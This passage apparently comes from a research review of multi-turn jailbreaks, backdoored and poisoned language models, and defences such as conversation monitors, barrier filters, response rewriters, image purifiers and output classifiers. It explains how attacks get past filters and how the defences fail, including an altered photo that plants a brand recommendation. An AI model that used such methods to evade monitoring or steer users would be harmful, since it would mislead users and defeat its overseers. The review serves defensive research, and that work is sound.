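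That difference also shrank as the conversations continued. For Llama 3 on one of the datasets, it fell from 56 points over the first three responses to 5 points over the last five. This was mainly because the clean model made more such suggestions later on. The histories came from conversations with the backdoored model, so treatment was usually already under discussion, and the clean model continued in the same direction. The backdoor matters most at the start, and after that the conversation history explains much of what the model says. An attacker may need to control only a few responses to influence the general direction of a conversation, but this gives little control over what the model says in a specific later response, such as the twelfth.

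Defences had limited success here too. Two filters for training data rejected none of the poisoned dialogues and a third rejected at most 0.6%, since each response looks like ordinary counselling. The researchers tried three other defences on one model and dataset. With Llama Guard, which blocks unsafe responses, the rate at which the model immediately recommended a drug fell from 84% to 57%. With one form of additional safety training, it fell to 51%. Either method reduced the three-stage attack's success rate from 66% to about 50%. DPO, another form of safety training, did not reduce either rate.

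## Can a defence that follows the whole conversation stop the attack in time?

Several newer defences against multi-turn jailbreaks check each message together with the earlier turns instead of on its own. They have to act before the model gives the harmful response, but if they act as soon as a sensitive subject comes up, they also block honest users.

### What does a check on single messages miss?

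A stateless filter scores the risk of each message separately. An attacker can split a harmful request into messages that each score below the filter's threshold, even if together they make the intent obvious.

In *Transient Turn Injection*, Rayhan and Jahan (2026) tested an extreme case in which even the target model can't see the earlier turns. An attacker model reads each response, writes the next prompt, and sends it in a new session with no history. They tried this on 13 models from 2024 and 2025, with 50 prompts each. Automated classifiers rated 2% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses as unsafe, compared with 8% for each of three OpenAI models and 40% for each of two Gemini Flash models.

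This is weaker evidence against stateless filters than it first appears. The classifiers also rated 40% to 64% of the prompts as unsafe, so a filter on single messages might have stopped many of them. The sample is also small. Each starting question leads to ten turns, so the 50 prompts for each model may come from only five questions.

The attack exposes a gap in any defence that relies on the conversation history, because that history is always empty. Rayhan and Jahan recommend that providers track risk across an account's sessions and limit how often a suspicious user can start a new session.

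### Does more history help a detector?

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, took a detector designed for single prompts, GradSafe, and applied it to conversations. GradSafe adds "Sure" after a prompt, as if the model had agreed to the request, and calculates the gradient of the loss for that reply. On a small set of safety-related weights, harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. The score of an input $x$ is the similarity between its gradient and the average direction for known harmful prompts:

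$$S(x) = \cos\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x),\, g_{\text{unsafe}}\right).$$

To score a conversation, the researchers slid a window of $W$ user messages along it and kept the detector's highest score from any position. The detector scores each message alone when $W = 1$, and all the user's messages together when the window covers the whole conversation. It leaves out the model's responses and runs before the model writes the next one.

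The attacks were the 537 successful conversations from the human red teamers described earlier. A three-message window achieved an AUC of 0.98 against 183 normal conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

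The threshold worked even less well on real conversations. At the setting that worked best on the Gemini conversations, the detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones. The Gemini conversations were polished exchanges about subjects such as cooking and travel, and most had only two turns. Real users bring up emotional and politically sensitive subjects, and their longer conversations give the detector more windows that could score high. The WildChat sample also contained some jailbreak templates, which the researchers kept because real traffic contains them, so a few of the false alarms were arguably correct.

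The table shows the AUC against real conversations for different window sizes.

| Messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, longer windows made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen2.5, where scoring all the messages together worked best, though still not well.

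The Crescendo results show the problem with distributed intent more clearly than the stateless attack does. With windows of three or more messages, the detector usually scored successful attacks lower than ordinary conversations. The attack messages are calm and formal, and the harmful content appears only in the model's responses, which the detector doesn't receive. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, did worse still when it checked the same messages one at a time, with an AUC of 0.14. Its developers designed it to check responses as well, so this result tests whether user messages alone reveal an attack more than it tests Llama Guard.

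Even the best setting would be hard to use. With one-message windows on Llama, the detector caught 51% of the human attacks at a threshold that flagged 10% of normal conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

### A barrier around unsafe conversations

Control engineers design robots to avoid collisions and also any position from which a collision is unavoidable. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) applies this idea to conversations.

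Their filter first converts the user's message at turn $k$ into a vector $e_k$ that represents its meaning. A small neural network $f$ combines this vector with a summary of the conversation so far, called the state:

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, e_k), \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

During training, a second network has to predict the meaning of the model's response from the state and the message. The state therefore has to capture what matters for the next response. A third network, the safety predictor, estimates how a judge would score that response from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as unsafe. The predictor's output is the probability of a 5 minus the probability of the most likely safe score:

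$$h(x_{k-1}, e_k) = p(5) - \max_{y \in \{1,2,3,4\}} p(y).$$

The filter blocks the message if $h + \eta \ge 0$, where $\eta$ is a safety margin. The neural barrier function itself is the worst case over all messages $e$ that the user might reasonably send next:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{e}\, h(x, e) + \eta.$$

If $\phi(x)$ is negative, no such message can lead from state $x$ to a response that the predictor considers unsafe.

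The networks learned from attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, with GPT-4o as the judge. The training also rewards a safe prediction one turn ahead, except in the last three turns of a conversation, when it may already be too late. This look-ahead made a large difference in some tests. For example, it lowered the success rate of ActorAttack, which approaches the harmful subject through related people and things, from 38.5% to 13.5% against the filtered GPT-3.5-turbo.

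Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if, at every turn, the barrier function is negative for the current state and for every state that the next message could produce. But the proof assumes that a response is safe whenever the predictor classifies it as safe, and that the learned state describes the real conversation. Nobody can check every message the user might send, so the researchers assume that known attack methods already produce the worst possible message at each turn. A better attack would break the guarantee. In practice, the filter checks only the message that the user has sent, and the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

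The table shows attack success rates on two models from 2025. The last column gives refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 with the filter | 4.0% | 15.0% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% |
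| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the filter | 11.0% | 30.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The filter transferred well from GPT-3.5-turbo to these models, although it hardly slowed Crescendo on Claude. False refusals roughly doubled.

A strict margin blocks more harmless questions than the XSTest results suggest. On Llama 3 8B, a margin of 0.001 lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 66.0% to 46.7%. The researchers counted each blocked question as a wrong answer, so the filter must have blocked about 29% of the questions that the model would have answered correctly. They recommend a margin of 0.0005, which kept ActorAttack's success rate to 5.5%. Their MMLU results for slightly smaller and larger margins suggest that this margin would still block roughly 9% to 15% of those questions.

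The margins are small because the predictor's outputs can be very close together. In one published conversation about heist films, the output was 0.0002 for a message that asked for a plan and −0.0009 for a milder message that replaced it. The filter blocks only the first message when there is no margin, but a margin of 0.001 makes it block both.

Hu and colleagues also tested an attack adapted to the filter. At each turn, it generated three possible messages and sent the one the filter rated most dangerous. On GPT-3.5-turbo with no margin, this raised Crescendo's success rate only from 43.0% to 43.5%. But someone trying to get past a filter would send the message it rated safest, so this is a weak test of evasion.

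### Weighing two explanations of the user's intent

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), a defence published in August, has the model write an assessment of the conversation before each response. An unrelated attack by He and colleagues, which credits each message separately, is also called TRACE. Here, the name means the defence.

The model first lists any signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then makes the best case that the user's intent is benign and the best case that it is harmful, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. The user sees only the response, which depends on this score. At 1 or 2 the model answers normally, and at 4 or 5 it declines. A score of 3 means that the conversation is moving toward harm but the current question is not yet harmful, so the model gives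 general information without practical details.

Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example assessments. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded accurate risk scores and responses that fitted the right action. Underestimating the risk by one point was penalised twice as heavily as overestimating it by one point. This stage cut the average attack success rate from 29.0% to 14.5%, and the model also answered more harmless requests than after the first stage.

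The table compares TRACE with other defences for Llama 3.1 8B on 120 harmful requests. The average covers seven attacks, four of which have their own columns. The last column shows how often the model fully answered harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Defence | X-Teaming | Crescendo | ICON | Foot-In-The-Door | Average | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 74.2% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
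| Llama Guard 3 | 89.2% | 49.1% | 70.0% | 25.8% | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Barrier function | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.5% | 74.2% | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard | 58.3% | 28.3% | 65.0% | 37.5% | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Red Queen Guard | 30.8% | 20.8% | 80.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 44.2% | 10.0% | 69.2% | 24.2% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 20.8% | 14.2% | 1.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE has the lowest average attack success rate and refuses no more harmless requests than the undefended model. The barrier function stopped ICON but barely affected X-Teaming. The comparison is a little unfair to the barrier function, because Miah and colleagues ran it with no margin. In tests by Hu and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, a margin of 0.001 cut Crescendo's success rate from 36% to 18%, but at that setting the filter also blocked many exam questions.

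TRACE also had an advantage because its training data included five of the seven attacks. Those five succeeded 12.5% of the time on average against TRACE and 35.2% against STAIR, a model trained to reason about safety in single prompts. For the two attacks that TRACE had not trained on, Foot-In-The-Door and AMA, the averages were 19.6% against TRACE and 22.1% against STAIR, a difference of about three requests out of 120. So against new attacks, TRACE's main advantage over STAIR may be that it still answers honest users. The same training worked about equally well on Qwen3-8B, where the average success rate fell from 77.0% to 13.8%.

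TRACE detects manipulation and declines to answer more often as an attack develops. At turn one, it found signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations and answered normally in 97%. At turn seven, it found signs in 85% and declined in 76%. However, an attack that succeeds early usually stops there, so the conversations that reach turn seven probably include a larger share in which TRACE was already resisting.

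The assessment takes time and computing power. It averaged 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 under attack, while STAIR's reasoning averaged 594 and 660. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the format could try to manipulate the assessment or avoid the listed signs.

### Training the model on multi-turn attacks

Safety training can also change how the model responds without adding a filter or an assessment. X-Guard learns from attack conversations in which safe responses replace the harmful ones. Red Queen Guard uses DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. MTSA, another method from 2025, trains on attacks from several rounds of red teaming. He and colleagues object that its attacker learns to maximise only the harm in the immediate response.

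Defences trained on a fixed set of attacks can work better against some attacks than others. In the comparison above, Red Queen Guard reduced X-Teaming's success rate by 60 points, but ICON's by less than seven. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse the same attack messages they used for the barrier function. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 42.5% to 7.0%, while Opposite-day's rose from 40.5% to 44.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute such increases to harmless examples in the training data.

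Training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. When Hu and colleagues used DPO on Llama 3 8B, ActorAttack's success rate fell to 6.5%, but refusals on PHTest, another set of harmless requests, rose from 27% to 60%. The barrier function with the recommended margin did slightly better against ActorAttack, and the model refused only 32% of PHTest requests.

He and colleagues used their measure of each turn's importance to decide what to train on. In successful attacks, they rewrote the model's responses at the last turn, where the harmful content appears, and at the earlier turns that the attack needed. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the rewritten responses. Their own attack's success rate fell from 87.8% to 9.4%, and ActorAttack's fell from 47.2% to 15.7%. Training on an older dataset, SafeMT, lowered ActorAttack's success rate further, to 3.1%, but lowered their own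 attack's only to 28.3%. This difference on their own attack isn't surprising, since He and colleagues built their training data from it.

According to He and colleagues, rewriting the earlier turns helps the model step in before the harmful request arrives, but the benefit they measured is tiny. Across the three attack methods they tested, 46 of 477 attacks succeeded without the rewritten turns and 43 succeeded with them. They also credit the method with avoiding unnecessary refusals, but the comparison behind this claim includes tests of knowledge, maths and science, and none of false refusals.

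*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which describes safety training for vision-language models, measures more directly whether a defence holds long enough. Besides the usual success rate, it reports failures at the last turn, the worst response in each conversation, and the estimated share of conversations that remain safe through turn eight. The training improved all of these measures for both model sizes tested. Reporting when conversations first fail would also be useful in research on chosen turns.

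### Would these defences notice a product recommendation?

Suppose an honest user uploads an altered photo, asks three ordinary questions about bread, and then asks which flour to buy. The model recommends Tallow Hill. The tests above use harmful requests, so we can only infer from how these defences work whether they would stop this attack.

The barrier function almost certainly wouldn't stop the attack. Its state depends only on the text of the user's messages, so it gives the same output whether or not the photo is altered. A backdoor in the model wouldn't change the function's output either, if the user's messages are normal. The filter might block the flour question by mistake, as it blocks some exam questions, but it would do so just as often without an attack. The version of GradSafe that Sheta and colleagues tested also scores only the user's text, so it would miss the altered photo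 too.

If the attacker's text is in the user's message, for example in a web page the user pastes in, both detectors would receive it. But they were trained to recognise requests for harmful content. A judge would score a flour recommendation 1, and the barrier function treats scores up to 4 as safe.

TRACE receives the model's earlier responses as well, and its list of warning signs includes hidden instructions, so it might notice an instruction planted in a web page. However, its guidelines base the risk score on whether the conversation is heading towards harm, not on the number of warning signs, and recommending flour is harmless. The altered photo contains no visible instruction and the user's intent is benign, so TRACE would most likely answer normally, and it doesn't check the response afterwards. The assessment might still disrupt the attack by accident, because it puts about 250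 tokens between the question and the answer, and the attacker may not have optimised the image for that.

Safety training is unlikely to help either, because the flour sentence isn't harmful. Changing the weights could weaken an image optimised for the original model, but the altered images that made the model recommend GameStop worked about as well on two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL. The turn-number backdoor also persisted through further fine-tuning on three of four models.

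A provider might have a better chance if it compared conversations. Rayhan and Jahan suggest looking for unusual patterns across sessions and users, though they have repeated jailbreak attempts in mind. If one altered photo reached thousands of people, a little-known brand of flour would appear in many unrelated conversations. The provider could notice this pattern even if no single conversation looked suspicious, but probably only after many users had read the recommendation.

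## Can changing the input or checking the output break control of the wording?

A provider can disrupt an attack without recognising it. Paraphrasing every message, compressing every picture or rewriting every response might break an attack that depends on exact tokens or pixels. But a defence that changes the exact wording can still let the attacker's message through in other words. Preventing harmful content, preventing the target string and preventing the same message in other words are therefore three different effects, and we can learn little about one by testing another.

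### Four answers about flour

Suppose an attacker wants the model to say "You should buy Tallow Hill flour" and a defence changes the wording of the model's answer. The table shows how four possible answers score on exact match and on the graded score described earlier, which divides the length of the longest shared series of words by the length of the longer text.

| Answer | Exact match | Graded score | Recommends the brand |
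|---|---|---|---|
| You should buy Tallow Hill flour | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| For this loaf, buy Tallow Hill flour | No | 0.57 | Yes |
| You should buy strong white flour | No | 0.67 | No |
| You should not buy Tallow Hill flour | No | 0.86 | No |

The second answer fails exact match but misleads the user as much as the first. It has the lowest graded score, below an honest answer and a warning against the brand. If a defence always turned the first answer into the second, a study based on exact match would report no successful attacks, even though just as many users would buy the flour. A harmfulness judge would not detect the attack at all.

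### Why is exact control fragile?

A search such as greedy coordinate gradient picks each token of a suffix for its effect on the probability of the target string, and the result often means nothing to a reader. A paraphrase would probably drop it altogether. Random edits damage it too. If software changes each character with a probability of 10%, a suffix of 80 characters stays intact with a probability of

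$$0.9^{80} \approx 0.0002.$$

Some suffixes may tolerate a few changes, so the attack could work more often than that.

A long target string is also fragile, because a small drop in each token's probability makes the whole string much less likely. Many responses that don't match it exactly might still recommend the flour in slightly different words.

A plain instruction to recommend Tallow Hill works through its meaning, which a paraphrase or a few typing errors usually don't change. Even forged template tags still helped the attacker after random changes to some of their characters. Broad triggers are also hard to remove by editing the input. The altered photos worked nearly as well when users reworded the trigger question, and filtering the user's messages did almost nothing to stop the turn-number backdoor.

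### Paraphrasing, random edits and back-translation

Researchers proposed several input defences when most jailbreaks consisted of a single message. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. One has a language model paraphrase each message before the protected model receives it. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the message and combines the results. Backtranslation reconstructs a likely request from the model's response and checks whether the model refuses that request.

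According to Gong and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that paraphrasing could be substantially more effective against jailbreaks than adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks. SmoothLLM was designed to counter attacks that stop working when the prompt changes slightly.

Multi-turn attacks are much less sensitive to such changes. Gong and colleagues ran five of them against GPT-4o with 159 harmful requests. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. Paraphrasing lowered this to 54.6%, SmoothLLM to 55.2% and Backtranslation to 44.6%. The attackers write ordinary sentences and can revise them after seeing the defended model's responses, so they adapt to the defence without needing to know about it. An attacker who targeted a specific defence might do even better.

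Backtranslation would not stop the flour attack, because the reconstructed request would be something like "Which flour should I buy?", which the model has no reason to refuse. Paraphrasing might destroy an optimised suffix in a planted document, if the software paraphrases documents as well as messages. But the attacker could then use a plain instruction instead. In the tests by Dinh Ho and colleagues, the best of ten instructions did about as well as the suffix on two of three models.

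### Cleaning the image

Image defences are also meant to remove details that the attack needs. JPEG compression discards fine detail. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the picture, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes with it. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that the average success rate of its image attack fell from 43.25% to 25.83% with a purifier called DiffPure, and to 29.39% with JPEG compression.

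*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tested attackers who know the defence. The agent in the test uses Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models vulnerable to visual memory injection, to pick a requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product to make the agent pick it. Each pixel value can change by up to 64/255, eight times the limit in visual memory injection, so the changes are visible.

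The table shows how often the agent still picked the right product across 60 pages. Without a defence, it did so on at most 38% of the pages, since one version of the attack alone succeeded on 62%.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker optimises against it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Stronger diffusion purifier | 89.2% | 80.8% |

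JPEG and random noise barely helped even against the unaware attacker, who had already prepared some of the images to survive compression, resizing and noise. The purifiers did much better, although a stronger attack could lower their results further. On unaltered shop pages, they lowered accuracy by 3.0 and 5.3 points. Purifiers can lower accuracy more when the model has to read text in a photo. Accuracy fell by 35.7 points when the researchers shrank the photo to the size the diffusion model expects, compared with 4.0 points when they purified it in tiles at its original size.

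JPEG compression can look more effective against subtler changes. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study, PRAC, in which compression reduced an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker included compression in the optimisation, the rate rose to 53.3%. An attacker who posts an altered photo on social media has good reason to include compression, because many sites compress uploads. The main experiments by Schlarmann and Hein don't include compression or any other defence.

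Another approach is to make the vision encoder, the part of the model that converts an image into vectors, less sensitive to small changes. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes a widely used encoder so that an altered image produces nearly the same vector as the clean one did originally. If $\phi$ is the new encoder and $\phi_0$ the old one, the training minimises

$$\max_{\lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_0(x) \rVert^2,$$

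averaged over images $x$, where $z$ is the worst alteration within the limit $\epsilon$. In a published example, the new encoder made a LLaVA model resist a targeted attack with changes of up to 4/255. Visual memory injection allows twice that. *Grounding-Driven Attack* also cautions that the gains from robust encoders often fail to transfer fully to vision-language models.

These tests of purifiers and encoders cover single answers or decisions, not multi-turn conversations. A purifier that works when the user uploads the photo should protect every later turn. It would have to act before the model first processes the image, because Dobre and colleagues showed that the cache can carry the attacker's message after the image is gone. A full target sentence may be easier to disrupt than a choice between five products, but a partly successful purifier could change the wording and still leave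 the recommendation in place.

### Rewriting the model's responses

D-Judge, the defence that Gong and colleagues propose, targets the feedback that multi-turn attackers rely on. The attacker's judge model scores each response, and an attack such as X-Teaming treats turn $i$ as progress only if its score beats all earlier ones:

$$s_i > \max(s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

D-Judge rewrites each response to sound more harmful without changing its meaning, so the judge can give a harmless response a high score. The attack may then stop because the judge wrongly marks it as successful, or it may continue with messages based on false progress.

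The rewriter is a small Qwen3 model trained on differently worded versions of the same response. Llama Guard rated how unsafe each version was, and the rewriter learned to favor the version with the higher rating. Another model checks whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. If they don't, the software retries up to five times.

The table compares D-Judge with guard models that check each turn separately, conversation monitors, and two other methods that edit responses. The figures are success rates against GPT-4o. Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door appear under their initials.

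| Defence | Crescendo | CoA | ActorBreaker | FITD | X-Teaming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 75.5% | 37.1% | 24.1% | 73.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 64.2% | 25.8% | 17.0% | 62.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.7% | 54.1% | 20.1% | 15.1% | 58.0% | 40.4% |
| Barrier function (monitor) | 75.5% | 64.2% | 28.9% | 17.7% | 64.8% | 50.2% |
| Temporal Context Awareness (monitor) | 76.1% | 73.6% | 34.0% | 19.5% | 67.7% | 54.2% |
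| Aligner (edits responses) | 68.6% | 66.0% | 23.9% | 14.6% | 63.2% | 47.3% |
| ProAct (edits responses) | 72.9% | 43.4% | 34.2% | 18.5% | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| D-Judge | 12.0% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 17.0% | 8.6% |

The lead is large, but D-Judge doesn't remove harmful content. If the model writes a harmful response, the rewriter passes it on in blunter language. Gong and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's original response was harmful when the attack ended, so the low rates mean that most attacks stopped too early or went astray.

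The result therefore depends on how the attacker uses the scores. When X-Teaming kept going after a maximum score, its success rate against D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and a different scoring scale, X-Teaming succeeded 34.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% without the defence. The researchers didn't combine these two changes. Warning the judge that responses might be rewritten made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to work against messages that an attacker has prepared on another model. It is also unlikely to work against altered photos and planted documents, since a third party gets no feedback during the conversation.

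D-Judge rewords every response, so it could still break exact control by accident. But the user would probably still get the flour recommendation, since the check is supposed to preserve the meaning. The rewriter might even strengthen the recommendation. In one published example, the original response described ways some people illegally download copyrighted material. The rewrite was an instruction to use those methods, and the automatic check accepted it as equivalent. Similarly, "Some bakers use Tallow Hill flour" could become "Use Tallow Hill flour".

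In a study of 100 rewrites, people judged that 90% of those the check accepted gave the same amount of actionable information as the original. The other 10% suggest that honest users would sometimes get a materially different answer.

D-Judge moderately reduces the measured quality of useful answers. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers out of 10, GPT-4's average fell from 8.99 with no defence to 8.34 with D-Judge and 8.21 with Aligner. D-Judge lowered the score for writing from 9.65 to 8.25, while the score for coding rose slightly. On a test of whether the model follows precise instructions, accuracy fell from 84% to 83% with D-Judge and to 49% with Aligner. But neither test measures the loss of useful warnings, and the rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and hedging. Someone who asks about medication could therefore get a more confident answer than the model's original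 one.

Rewriting would also add about 2.4 seconds to a 300-token response, at 5.4 milliseconds per token and an average of 1.5 attempts.

### Classifiers that read the response in context

An output classifier can stop a harmful response however the attacker obtained it. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a set of written rules. The first generation used one classifier for the user's input and another for the response alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured a jailbreak's success by how many topics from a list the response covered. This measure counts harmful information in any wording.

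*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the first generation of classifiers. An attacker can scatter a request across harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or make the model answer in code words that look innocent without the question. The paper's new "exchange classifier" checks the response together with the conversation while the model is still writing, so it can stop the response partway through.

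The exchange classifier needed more compute, so the final version first uses a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

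| System | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less computation, but it is less certain that it is more robust. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries. If the discoveries were independent, they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models. No tester found an attack on the final system that made the model answer all eight questions in the required detail. Testers also found none on the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the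 bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

These rules don't cover flour recommendations. A company could add a rule against hidden advertising, but an honest recommendation and a planted one may contain exactly the same words. Even a classifier applied to the whole conversation couldn't determine from the text why the model recommended Tallow Hill. Repeating the question without the photo and checking whether the recommendation changes might help, but this requires generating another response, and the recommendation could change by chance, causing a false alarm.

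### Steering the model's internal state

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) try to correct a response while the model is generating it. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains a small network $b$ to distinguish the internal states that accompany safe responses from those that accompany unsafe ones. The method acts on individual tokens, unlike the barrier function for dialogue, which blocks user messages.

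Let $h_t$ be the model's internal state at token $t$. If $b(h_t)$ is negative, BarrierSteer looks for a new step $u$ from the previous state. It chooses the $u$ closest to the model's original step, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, that satisfies

$$\nabla b(h_t)^\top u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0,$$

then replaces $h_t$ with $h_{t-1} + u$. The condition requires movement towards the safe side, and a larger $\alpha$ demands a stronger correction. Tran and colleagues prove that this keeps the state safe or moves it in that direction, but only under local assumptions about how the state changes. The proof also doesn't guarantee a safe response if the network has learned the wrong boundary.

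The table shows attack success rates with and without BarrierSteer.

| Model | Nine attacks, without | Nine attacks, with | Adaptive attack, without | Adaptive attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 24.8% |

The near-zero rates are partly due to the defence's training data, which came from the same nine attack methods with different harmful requests. The defence was not trained on the adaptive attack, which still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma.

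Stronger correction can make a model much less useful. On Qwen2, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 lowered the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 29% to 77% and the general-knowledge score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Even the default setting nearly halved this model's score on maths problems, from 24.9% to 13.0%, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that BarrierSteer preserves performance. The other three models lost less than two points.

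None of the ten attacks is multi-turn. BarrierSteer makes no correction as long as the network classifies the state as safe, so it would probably leave a target string such as the flour sentence unchanged.

BarrierSteer can combine several separately trained networks, so a provider could add one for planted recommendations. Combining networks for 14 categories of harm reduced the share of harmful responses to 0.9%, compared with 4.7% on average for a single network and 22.8% for the unprotected model. The new network would need examples of the model giving the same advice honestly and under attack, and it would work only if the model's internal states differ between the two cases when the wording is the same.
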